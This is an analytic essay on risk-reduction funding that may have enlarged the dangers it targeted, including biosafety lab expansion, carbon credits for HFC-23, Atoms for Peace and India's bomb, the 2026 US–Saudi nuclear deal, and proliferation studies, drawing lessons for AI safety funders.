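# Risk-reduction funding that enlarged the danger it targeted: cases from other fields and what they imply for AI safety funders

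## How money meant to reduce a danger can increase it

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The federal government responded by paying for more laboratories to develop treatments for such germs. By 2007 the country had built or planned 15 laboratories of the highest-security class, up from 5 before the attacks, and experts expected the risk of an accident to grow with the number of laboratories.

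Those figures come from *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. The laboratory programme is a case of protective funding, meaning money given or spent with the stated purpose of reducing a particular danger. Protective funding from governments, charities and carbon markets has also targeted nuclear war, floods, forest fires and climate change. In each field, critics have argued that some of the funding increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

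Doctors call an injury caused by medical care "iatrogenic", and Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, applies the term to public policy. In medicine, a Harvard team reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that care had caused an injury in 3.7% of stays, with about 14% of those injuries fatal. That is a lot of harm, but not a good reason to avoid hospitals. Wiener distinguishes the "target risk" that a policy is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risks" that it creates, such as police chases that kill bystanders, pesticide bans that push farmers towards other hazardous chemicals, and levees that may make floods worse. He does not vouch for every example, and says that some claims of this kind are "no doubt exaggerated". He thinks three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm.

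### Hazard, exposure and the counterfactual

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a stock of pathogens, bomb material or a flooding river. The United Nations definition, in UNDRR's *Hazard*, excludes armed conflict, so it is too narrow for a subject that includes nuclear weapons. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard more broadly, as any source of danger with the potential to harm.

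Exposure means the people and property placed where the hazard can reach them. Two Pacific typhoons in 2013 show why it should be considered separately from the hazard. According to PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, Typhoon Lekima had winds of up to 240 kilometres per hour that October but harmed nobody, because nobody was in its path. Typhoon Haiyan, with winds of 315 kilometres per hour, affected 11 million people in November. Disaster researchers add a third component, vulnerability, which is how easily the exposed people are harmed. A chemical company can reduce any of the three by switching to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

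The counterfactual is what would have happened without the funding. People tend instead to compare the world after a programme with the world before it, which is often misleading. Wiener gives the example of a worker who removes asbestos from a building. The work is dangerous, but a worker who turned it down would have taken another job with its own dangers, so the clean-up added only the difference in risk between the two jobs.

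The net effect is the change in total expected harm, counting both the added hazard and the added protection. By the US government's count in 1997, for example, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Airbags were a new hazard, but their net effect was still to save many lives, though the benefit was much smaller on the passenger side, where the hazard fell on children.

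### Three tests for every case

A story about protection that backfired has to get through three separate questions:

1. Was reducing the danger a real purpose of the money?
2. Did the money cause more hazard or exposure than there would otherwise have been?
3. Did total expected harm rise, once the protection gained is counted?

The purpose test excludes spending that was labeled as safety but made for other reasons. If a government mainly wanted export orders or allies, the harm that followed may be serious, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of trying to protect people. Companies also have reasons to use the label. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on how researchers measure AI safety, describes firms presenting ordinary gains in their systems' capabilities as progress on safety. Because motives are usually mixed, protection need only have been one of the real reasons for the spending.

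The causation test requires a counterfactual, because a hazard that grew after the money arrived might have grown anyway. The best evidence compares the same people or plants with and without the payment. Such evidence exists for one case, the carbon credits that factories earned for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make another chemical. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an evaluation of those projects, found that plants produced significantly less of the gas in periods when they could claim no credits for destroying it. The laboratory case has no such comparison. GAO described the expansion as only "in part" a response to bioterrorism and emerging diseases, so universities and companies might have built some of the laboratories anyway.

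The net-effect test is the hard one. Many well-known examples pass the causation test but can't be shown to pass this one, because it requires weighing the added danger against the protection, and estimates of these can differ enormously. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, describe the Department of Homeland Security's assessments of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. The department first put the chance of an escape at over 70% across the building's 50-year life, then revised it to 0.11%, some 600 times lower. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, said the new figure rested on unsupported optimism about human error.

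The gap is even wider for research that makes viruses more transmissible. An ethical review, *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes two calculations based on the same data. One estimated between 10,000 and 10 million expected deaths per laboratory worker. The other, by the virologist Ron Fouchier, allowed for his own laboratory's precautions and estimated one laboratory-caused pandemic every 33 billion years. When estimates of the risk differ this much, even a good estimate of the benefits can't show whether they outweigh it.

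Part of the problem is that often no one is responsible for adding up the total risk. Wiener blames specialisation, among other things, because an agency is responsible for the risk it targets, while the side effects are someone else's responsibility. GAO found much the same when it surveyed twelve federal agencies with some connection to high-containment laboratories. None of them knew how many such laboratories the country had, and none was responsible for working out their combined risk.

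### A simple model of expected harm

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the second and third tests apart. Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways things could go, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a danger that comes from a number of similar sources:

expected harm = number of sources × chance of an event per source × harm per event

The number of sources and the chance per source describe the hazard. Exposure and vulnerability affect the harm per event, since an accident does more damage where more people are within reach.

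An imaginary country has ten sites that store a dangerous germ. Each site has a 2% chance of a release each year, and a release kills 100 people on average. The government then pays for twenty more sites and for better safety at all thirty, which halves each site's annual chance of a release to 1%. Some years later, research at the sites produces a treatment that cuts deaths per release by 40%.

| | Sites | Chance per site per year | Expected releases per year | Deaths per release | Expected deaths per year |
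|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| After the expansion | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| With the treatment | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |

Expected releases rise by 50%, although each site is twice as safe as before. A critic could correctly conclude from this that the hazard grew, but total harm falls by 10% because the treatment reduces deaths per release. The treatment had to cut those deaths by a third just to keep total harm from rising. If the research had produced nothing, total harm would have risen by 50%.

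These figures compare the periods before and after the programme, but its effect depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that scientists at the original ten sites would have found the same treatment without the expansion. There would then have been 10 × 2% × 60, or 12, expected deaths a year without the programme, so the programme increased expected deaths by 50%. Or suppose that private firms would have built the twenty extra sites anyway, to the old safety standard, and that nobody would have found the treatment. There would then have been 60 expected deaths a year without the programme, so the programme prevented 70% of them. The programme's actual results are the same in both cases. Disputes over these cases last so long because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

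All sites in the model are also equally safe, which is rarely true of real sites. The experts GAO consulted thought new laboratories with less experience would carry greater risks than established ones. If the annual chance of a release falls to 1% at the ten old sites in the example but is 2% at the twenty new ones, expected releases rise to 0.5 a year. Expected deaths are then 30 a year instead of 20, even with the treatment.

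The real chance of an escape from a single site is usually much smaller than 2%, but the risk accumulates across laboratories and years. Klotz and Sylvester found four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of American records, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. If p is that yearly chance, the chance of at least one escape from N laboratories over Y years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N×Y). For ten laboratories over ten years, this gives 18% at a yearly rate of 0.2%, and 91% at 2.4%, the rate that the first Kansas assessment implied.

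Safeguards can reduce the danger by comparable amounts. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations ended in an outbreak of 50 or more infections. Weekly staff testing cut that to 20% with a good test and quick isolation, and to 30% with a poor test and slower isolation. Weekly testing would roughly cancel out a doubling in the number of laboratories, but only on the better assumptions. High-containment laboratories do not routinely test staff who have no symptoms, so funders could still buy most of this protection. These results come from simulations, which leave out false positives.

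For some dangers, the last factor in the model can't lower the risk in this way. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, they might have no ability to cope afterwards. A later treatment can't help against a permanent catastrophe, so any protection has to come from fewer sources or a lower chance per source.

### Four routes to a larger danger

Protective funding can raise these factors by spreading dual-use capabilities, rewarding people for producing the hazard, changing the behaviour of the people it protects, or provoking rivals. One programme can do several of these at once.

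Knowledge, equipment and skill are dual use when they can serve both peaceful purposes, such as protection, and harmful ones. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* traces the dilemma to early twentieth-century nuclear physicists, some of whom hoped their work would deter war but feared it would lead to unjustified nuclear attacks. A grant can create new dual-use knowledge or spread existing knowledge to more people. In the model, both tend to raise the number of sources. The person who does the harm is often not the grant recipient, so vetting recipients addresses only part of the problem.

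Aid can also increase a danger without funding it directly, because it frees the recipient's own money for other uses, a property called fungibility. For example, a government might set aside $100 million to guard its weapons stores. If a foreign donor then pays for the guards, the government can spend its own $100 million on missiles. Every receipt for the aid would be for guards, but the donor would in effect have bought missiles. If the government would never have paid for guards itself, the donor's money does buy guards.

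A perverse incentive is a payment rule that rewards people for producing more of what the payer wants to reduce. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, carbon credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, so a factory could profit by making extra HFC-23 and destroying it.

Protection can also lead people to take more risk, as when a driver with good brakes follows the next car more closely. This response, called risk compensation, reduces the benefit of the protection, but total harm rises only if the added risk-taking causes more harm than the protection prevents.

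A country that wants to defend itself against a weapon may need to study that weapon, and to a rival the research can look like preparation for an attack. If the rival responds by starting its own programme, the new sources of danger will be abroad and won't appear in the funder's accounts.

This question matters to AI safety funders too, because some of their money, people and ideas have gone to organisations that do both safety and capabilities work. Safety work aims to make AI systems less dangerous, while capabilities work makes them more powerful. Open Philanthropy (2017), a major funder of safety work, backed OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, hoping to influence its approach to safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced his move from that funder to Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Ideas are harder to classify as safety or capabilities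 work. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic counts training AI models on human feedback as safety research, but acknowledges that the technique also generates economic value and that people in the field dispute the label.

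## Atoms for Peace and the spread of nuclear technology

In the 1950s the United States began supplying other countries with reactors, materials and training for civilian nuclear research. President Eisenhower presented the programme, Atoms for Peace, as a way to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made partly with the programme's help. Historians still disagree about whether Atoms for Peace did more to cause or to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

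### From secrecy to exports

Before Atoms for Peace, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology from spreading, as the political scientist Peter Lavoy recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. In 1946 a State Department report described work on atomic power and work on atomic bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and concluded that even a mainly peaceful national programme might yield bomb material. The United States proposed international control of the technology that June, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. In August Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made the whole American programme secret and in effect banned nuclear exports. The government also tried to buy up the world's uranium.

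Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union ended the US nuclear monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949, and it tested a far more powerful thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. American officials expected that Moscow would soon offer poorer countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and win a propaganda victory.

On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower warned the United Nations that the means to make nuclear weapons would spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some uranium and plutonium from their military stockpiles to a new international agency, which would store the material and distribute it for peaceful use. The agency would have none of the powers of ownership and punishment that had helped defeat the 1946 plan, because Eisenhower mainly wanted a modest first step that would draw Moscow into talks.

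Setting up such an agency would take years, so officials looked for something quicker. In August 1954 Congress changed the law to allow nuclear exports to any country that promised not to use them for weapons. The government then opened a school for foreign scientists at Argonne, a national laboratory near Chicago, declassified hundreds of nuclear studies, helped friendly countries build small research reactors, and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen governments. It also advertised the technology abroad, and nearly two million people visited an American exhibit in New Delhi in late 1955 that included working models and a 30-foot-high reactor diagram.

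The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The bank of military uranium never became important. The agency's lasting role was to promote civilian nuclear energy and run safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether a country is diverting civilian material to weapons.

Reducing the danger was a real purpose of the agency and its safeguards. The exports had more mixed purposes. Eisenhower's directive of March 1955 was meant to keep the United States ahead in the field, reduce Soviet influence and secure access to foreign uranium, and American companies wanted customers. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office. Still, the exports can't be treated as a separate programme, because they gave other countries a reason to accept inspections. Atoms for Peace passes the purpose test,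 but a good deal of the money spent in its name was ordinary Cold War foreign aid.

### What reactors and bombs have in common

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a civilian nuclear programme can lead to both.

Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant removes uranium-238, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5% uranium-235. At 5%, 19 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235. At 20%, 4 remain, and at 90%, a typical level for bombs, about 0.1 remain. A plant that makes 5% reactor fuel has therefore already removed 119 of the original 138 atoms, and the same machines can remove the rest.

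Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel, and it can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, are especially convenient for producing plutonium because they run on natural uranium, so their owner doesn't need an enrichment plant.

The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology goes back to the first reactor. *The Global Diffusion of Nuclear Technology* (Baracca, 2012) describes how Enrico Fermi's team built it for the American bomb project, to show that a chain reaction was possible and to find a way of making plutonium in quantity. For years after the war, every reactor built was military.

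Skills learned in civilian nuclear programmes also carry over to weapons work, and inspectors can't remove them. According to Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and the United States trained South African scientists under civilian programmes, and that experience later helped both countries towards the bomb.

### India, from research reactor to nuclear test

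India was interested in nuclear energy before Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, dates India's nuclear programme to 1945, when the physicist Homi Bhabha founded a research institute that would work on nuclear energy. The government set up an atomic energy commission in 1948. But India lacked equipment, and foreign suppliers contributed to its reactors from the first one onwards.

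CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that started up in 1960, was the reactor that mattered most for India's bomb. Canada supplied it on generous terms, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. Lavoy puts the American sale at 10 tons, in February 1955. Other histories usually give 21 tons, probably because they count a larger contract from the following year. The United States was so keen to have India as a customer that it offered the heavy water years before the reactor was ready.

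India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier had the right to send inspectors, and the promise did not define "peaceful".

Hints of trouble appeared early. In January 1955 Bhabha asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, and Washington refused. That May he asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions", but Washington insisted on them. In September the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, told a State Department official that without effective international controls even a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium.

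Lavoy writes that American officials never suspected Bhabha of seeking a bomb. That is compatible with Rabi's warning, because Rabi expected the plutonium itself to create the temptation to build one, whatever anyone intended at the time. A promise made in 1956 could not bind the governments that would have the plutonium later.

American rules "ordinarily" required countries to send used fuel to the United States for reprocessing, but officials did not enforce this strictly, and other suppliers were laxer still. India instead reprocessed the fuel from CIRUS at its own plant at Trombay. Tellis notes that foreigners had helped to build this plant too. It used a chemical method that American scientists had developed for their weapons programme and that the United States had since declassified. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful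 nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. The United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosives for digging and mining, which made India's description more plausible than it may sound now.

From 1954 to 1974, American lending and grants to India under the programme came to over $93 million. About $70 million of this paid for building and running a power reactor at Tarapur, which did not supply the plutonium for the test. Because money is fungible, the subsidy may have freed Indian funds for other nuclear work, but there is no evidence of how much. The heavy water, a much smaller contribution, did more for the bomb than the bulk of the aid.

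India would probably have managed without the United States, but later. It opened its own heavy-water plant in 1962, so a lack of American heavy water might have delayed CIRUS by a few years. If India had also lacked the Canadian reactor, the foreign training and the published chemistry, the delay would have been much longer. Lavoy agrees with the programme's critics that India would have found it much harder to build a bomb without Atoms for Peace. The case meets the causation test for speed and cost, but not for India's wish to have the technology.

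### Israel, Pakistan and Iran

Lavoy names India, Israel and Pakistan as countries that diverted American nuclear aid to military use. But Israel and Pakistan made most of their bomb material with equipment that came from elsewhere. Iran, which has not built a bomb, also received nuclear help from several sources.

| Country | American aid | Other suppliers | Theft and the black market |
|---|---|---|---|
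| Israel | A small research reactor and training | France: the Dimona reactor and its plutonium plant. Norway: heavy water | Suspected but never proved: enriched uranium missing from a plant in Pennsylvania |
| Pakistan | A small research reactor and training | Canada: a power reactor. China: help with bomb design | Centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, and parts bought covertly in Europe |
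| Iran | A research reactor, its fuel and equipment for handling radioactive material | Russia: a power reactor at Bushehr | Centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's smuggling network |

The American contribution in Pakistan came earlier and was less direct. Pakistan had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace. Lavoy thinks cheap foreign help made it easier for enthusiasts in such countries to persuade their leaders that reactors, and later enrichment plants, were feasible. If he is right, the programme helped create the organisation that Khan later joined, though it did not supply the centrifuges.

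Iran is the clearer case of misused American equipment. The United States aided its nuclear programme from 1957 until the revolution of 1979, partly to strengthen a military alliance and partly to influence Iranian oil pricing. The aid included hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium. Fuhrmann reports that from 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly practised reprocessing with material it had irradiated in the American-supplied reactor. By then the government Washington had chosen to help no longer existed. But Iran's centrifuges, which later caused the most alarm, came through Khan.

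These histories show how aid can contribute to a weapons programme, but not how often it does, because they start from the countries that became a problem. Finding out how often it does requires comparing all recipients, which the next section does.

### Weiss and Lavoy on the net effect

Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who had helped write the American nuclear export law of 1978, concluded in 2003 that Atoms for Peace had clearly accelerated proliferation by helping some countries build more advanced arsenals than they otherwise would have. Lavoy, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of Eisenhower's speech, called this "correct but somewhat incomplete". In his view, the programme also produced the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. He regards the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries gave up the right to build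 a bomb, as a refined version of the same bargain.

Lavoy accepts Weiss's claim that Atoms for Peace enlarged the hazard, but his reply concerns the net effect. The programme increased the number of countries able to make a bomb, but it may have reduced the chance that any one of them would do so.

Lavoy offers two main pieces of evidence that the lower chance of each country building a bomb outweighed the increase in the number of countries able to build one. The first is that the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed in single digits, far below the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. But those forecasts are weak evidence of how many states would have built a bomb without Atoms for Peace. The forecasters may have overestimated how many governments wanted one, and alliances with the superpowers gave many governments a reason not to build one.

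Lavoy's second point is that the new rules and inspections helped to stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. These are real successes, though American pressure explains much of what happened in Taiwan and South Korea, both dependent allies. Argentina and Brazil are awkward examples because Lavoy also lists them among the countries where American promotion created an appetite for nuclear research. If so, the programme deserves some credit for solving a problem there that it had helped to cause.

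The civilian benefits also count, but in India they were smaller than promised. Bhabha predicted in 1954 that the country would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. Tellis found that it had 7,425 megawatts in 2024, about 3% of its electricity. Sanctions after the 1974 test account for part of the delay.

Lavoy's strongest point is that if the United States had kept its nuclear secrets, the Soviet Union, Canada, France and Britain could still have exported reactors, perhaps with no common inspectorate. But the United States could have pushed for the inspectorate without sending heavy water to a reactor that nobody would inspect. Aid with enforced conditions would probably have been better than either secrecy or the programme that Eisenhower's officials ran. Whether that programme was better than secrecy remains uncertain.

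### Tighter rules after 1974

India's test showed that a promise of peaceful use was not enough. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agreed to require safeguards on their exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Without common rules, a buyer could turn down a strict supplier and go to a lax one.

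Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons now had to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those with no American equipment, before it could buy American reactors or fuel. It also needed American consent to reprocess or enrich the material it bought, and would lose its supplies if it tested a nuclear explosive. These conditions addressed the weaknesses that CIRUS had exposed, but one supplier could do little alone. When the United States stopped sending fuel to Tarapur, France agreed to supply it instead.

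The new safeguards left a gap because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. In 1997, after secret work in Iraq and North Korea came to light, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. More than 140 countries now have one. The United States has also asked some partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a condition that became known as the "gold standard" after the United Arab Emirates accepted it in 2009.

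### The US–Saudi agreement of 2026

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with neither of these protections. Saudi Arabia has no weapons programme and has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

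The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists non-proliferation among the aims, alongside exports, jobs and a closer partnership with Riyadh. The agreement is therefore a weak example of protective funding. It better illustrates the trade-off Eisenhower's officials faced when deciding which exports to allow and on what conditions.

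The agreement does not give Saudi Arabia advance permission to enrich uranium. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If they decide to go ahead, they must negotiate further arrangements, and enrichment would at first have to stay below 5%. The limit could rise to 19.9% after a second study. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* calls that increase dangerous, because a secret plant could turn 19.9% enriched uranium into bomb material very quickly.

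The United States might build and run any Saudi plant itself, to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. Davenport doubts that this would stop information from leaking, or that the United States could secure the plant in a war. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support it.

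The inspection terms are weaker than the Additional Protocol's. IAEA inspectors would get extra access, but only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites and no access to centrifuge research that does not involve nuclear material. The association adds that supplying enrichment technology on these terms would breach Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines that the United States itself championed.

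The agreement's defenders reply that few agreements meet the strictest standard. Only two of America's 26 current agreements do, those with the Emirates and Taiwan (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). But Saudi Arabia would be much more unusual in lacking an Additional Protocol. The only current partners without one are Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system.

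Defenders also argue that if the United States refused, Saudi Arabia would buy from China or Russia on looser terms. One of the Center's contributors thinks the agreement gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment, because it commits the Saudis to working only with American companies. Officials made a similar argument about Soviet exports in 1953. It is a good argument for reactors but much less convincing for enrichment. Menton notes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers, so a refusal to discuss it might not have sent the Saudis elsewhere. She also points out that the public text omits the details of the exclusivity commitment. Two confidential letters accompany the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how long the commitment lasts or how firm it is.

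The risk also extends beyond Saudi Arabia. The Emirates may ask to revise their own agreement if a neighbour gets better terms, and the Arms Control Association argues that Iran will not accept a halt to enrichment and stricter inspections if Saudi Arabia does not face similar demands.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review. He has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. On 1 December the Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey said they expected a vote within days on their resolution to block it, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The resolution is unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January, and it would need a majority large enough to override a veto.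 AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month, although the incoming Democratic Congress could make it hard to carry out.

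## Did civilian nuclear aid lead countries to seek the bomb?

India's test shows that civilian nuclear aid can lead to a bomb, but dozens of other countries received such aid and never tried to build one. Since 2009 several political scientists have compared large numbers of countries to find out whether the aid made a difference, and they disagree, partly because they counted different things.

Most of these studies use data on country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so France in the 1960s counts as ten. For each one, the researcher records whether the country had nuclear aid or reactors and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a bomb, then checks whether those events were more common with aid than without it, allowing for other things that might matter, such as wealth, industry and dangerous neighbours.

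### Two thousand cooperation agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, made the broadest case against aid. He compiled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to supply another country with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

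The title refers to the idea that aid makes a bomb easier to build. A government that already has trained physicists and a working reactor has less left to do, so it may start a weapons program in response to a crisis that would not have led it to start from nothing. This would explain why aid and threats matter most in combination, since a country needs both the means to build a bomb and a reason to want one.

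Fuhrmann found the effect even for training scientists and supplying research reactors, which suppliers usually regard as harmless. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" aid does not exist. If he is right, suppliers can't solve the problem by holding back only their most dangerous equipment. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of a weapons programme.

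In the summer of 2010, International Security, which had published Fuhrmann's article, ran an exchange about it that included Fuhrmann himself (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). Matthew Kroenig already believed that foreign help spreads nuclear weapons, but his own research concerned a much narrower kind of help.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) counted only "sensitive assistance", meaning help designing or building a bomb, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. It left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining, research reactors and power reactors, all of which can be part of ordinary civilian cooperation. By this definition, twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000: Algeria, Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Japan,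 Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan.

He also studied a different outcome, acquiring a bomb rather than starting a programme. Nine countries acquired one in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. With other factors held constant, the help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries in his data that had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%, or a little over fourfold. The second comparison is fairer because it leaves out countries that had no interest in a bomb.

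Neither estimate is precise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 times for the first and 1.1 to 17 times for the second. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

Suppliers do not choose recipients at random, so Kroenig also matched recipients with the most similar countries that had received no sensitive help, based on income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. But matching can only remove measured differences, and he had no measure of how badly a government wanted a bomb.

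Foreign help plausibly makes a bomb easier to build. Enrichment centrifuges spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. Iraq spent the 1980s trying one enrichment method after another without success. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, by contrast, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Foreign help also saves time, which gives other governments less chance to intervene. Egypt fits this explanation less well. Kroenig describes it as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, but he also lists France as helping it with reprocessing from 1980.

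A bigger problem for judging protective funding is that the suppliers in the three clearest successes in Kroenig's data meant to arm a friendly country. France gave Israel a bomb design and invited Israeli observers to French nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan a design and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it wanted China to be able to deter an American attack. These cases therefore fail the purpose test. They are good evidence of how enrichment and reprocessing technology can help a government that wants a bomb, but poor evidence of how often well-meant civilian aid leads to one.

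The IAEA also inspects nuclear programs, so its aid is closer to protective funding. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's technical projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. In their introduction to the same journal issue, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) listed this among the strongly counterintuitive results.

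GAO reported in 2009 that American officials who screened these proposed projects for proliferation risks usually had little information beyond the titles. Better screening might have stopped some risky projects, but it would not have addressed Fuhrmann's worry that ordinary training also adds to the risk.

### Power reactors and weapons programmes

Nicholas Miller reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He studied countries that were running or building power reactors, and left out aid agreements and research reactors. Twenty-eight countries had a power programme at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He counted a country as pursuing them if it took serious steps, such as a cabinet decision or building equipment with no other use.

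Ten countries had a nuclear power programme while they pursued the bomb, but only five started the power programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of those five, only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars still disagree about whether it wanted a bomb at all.

Miller then compared country-years from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of programmes started in this table follow from his percentages.

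| Power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, and countries with power programmes were more than twice as likely to start one. At those annual rates, about 14% of countries with power programmes would seek a bomb over 30 years, compared with 6% of the rest.

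The second comparison has a p-value of 0.10, meaning that if reactors made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The first has a p-value of 0.70, so its gap could easily be due to chance.

Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build power reactors and better able to build bombs. To separate these influences, Miller ran nine regressions, combining three measures of a power programme (whether any reactors were operating or under construction, whether any were operating, and how many were operating) with three sets of controls. The first set controlled only for time, the second added income and industrial capacity, and the third added politics, including rivalries, alliances and trade. Power programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking a bomb in seven of the nine regressions, but none of the nine estimates was distinguishable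 from zero at the usual 95% level.

The result that looked worst for nuclear power weakened when Iran was left out or controls were added. Without controls for income or industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction multiplied the odds of seeking a bomb by about 2.7. Leaving out Iran, whose half-built reactor stood idle when its weapons programme began, cut that to 2.1. Controlling for income and industry in the full data cut it to 1.4. In that model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24.

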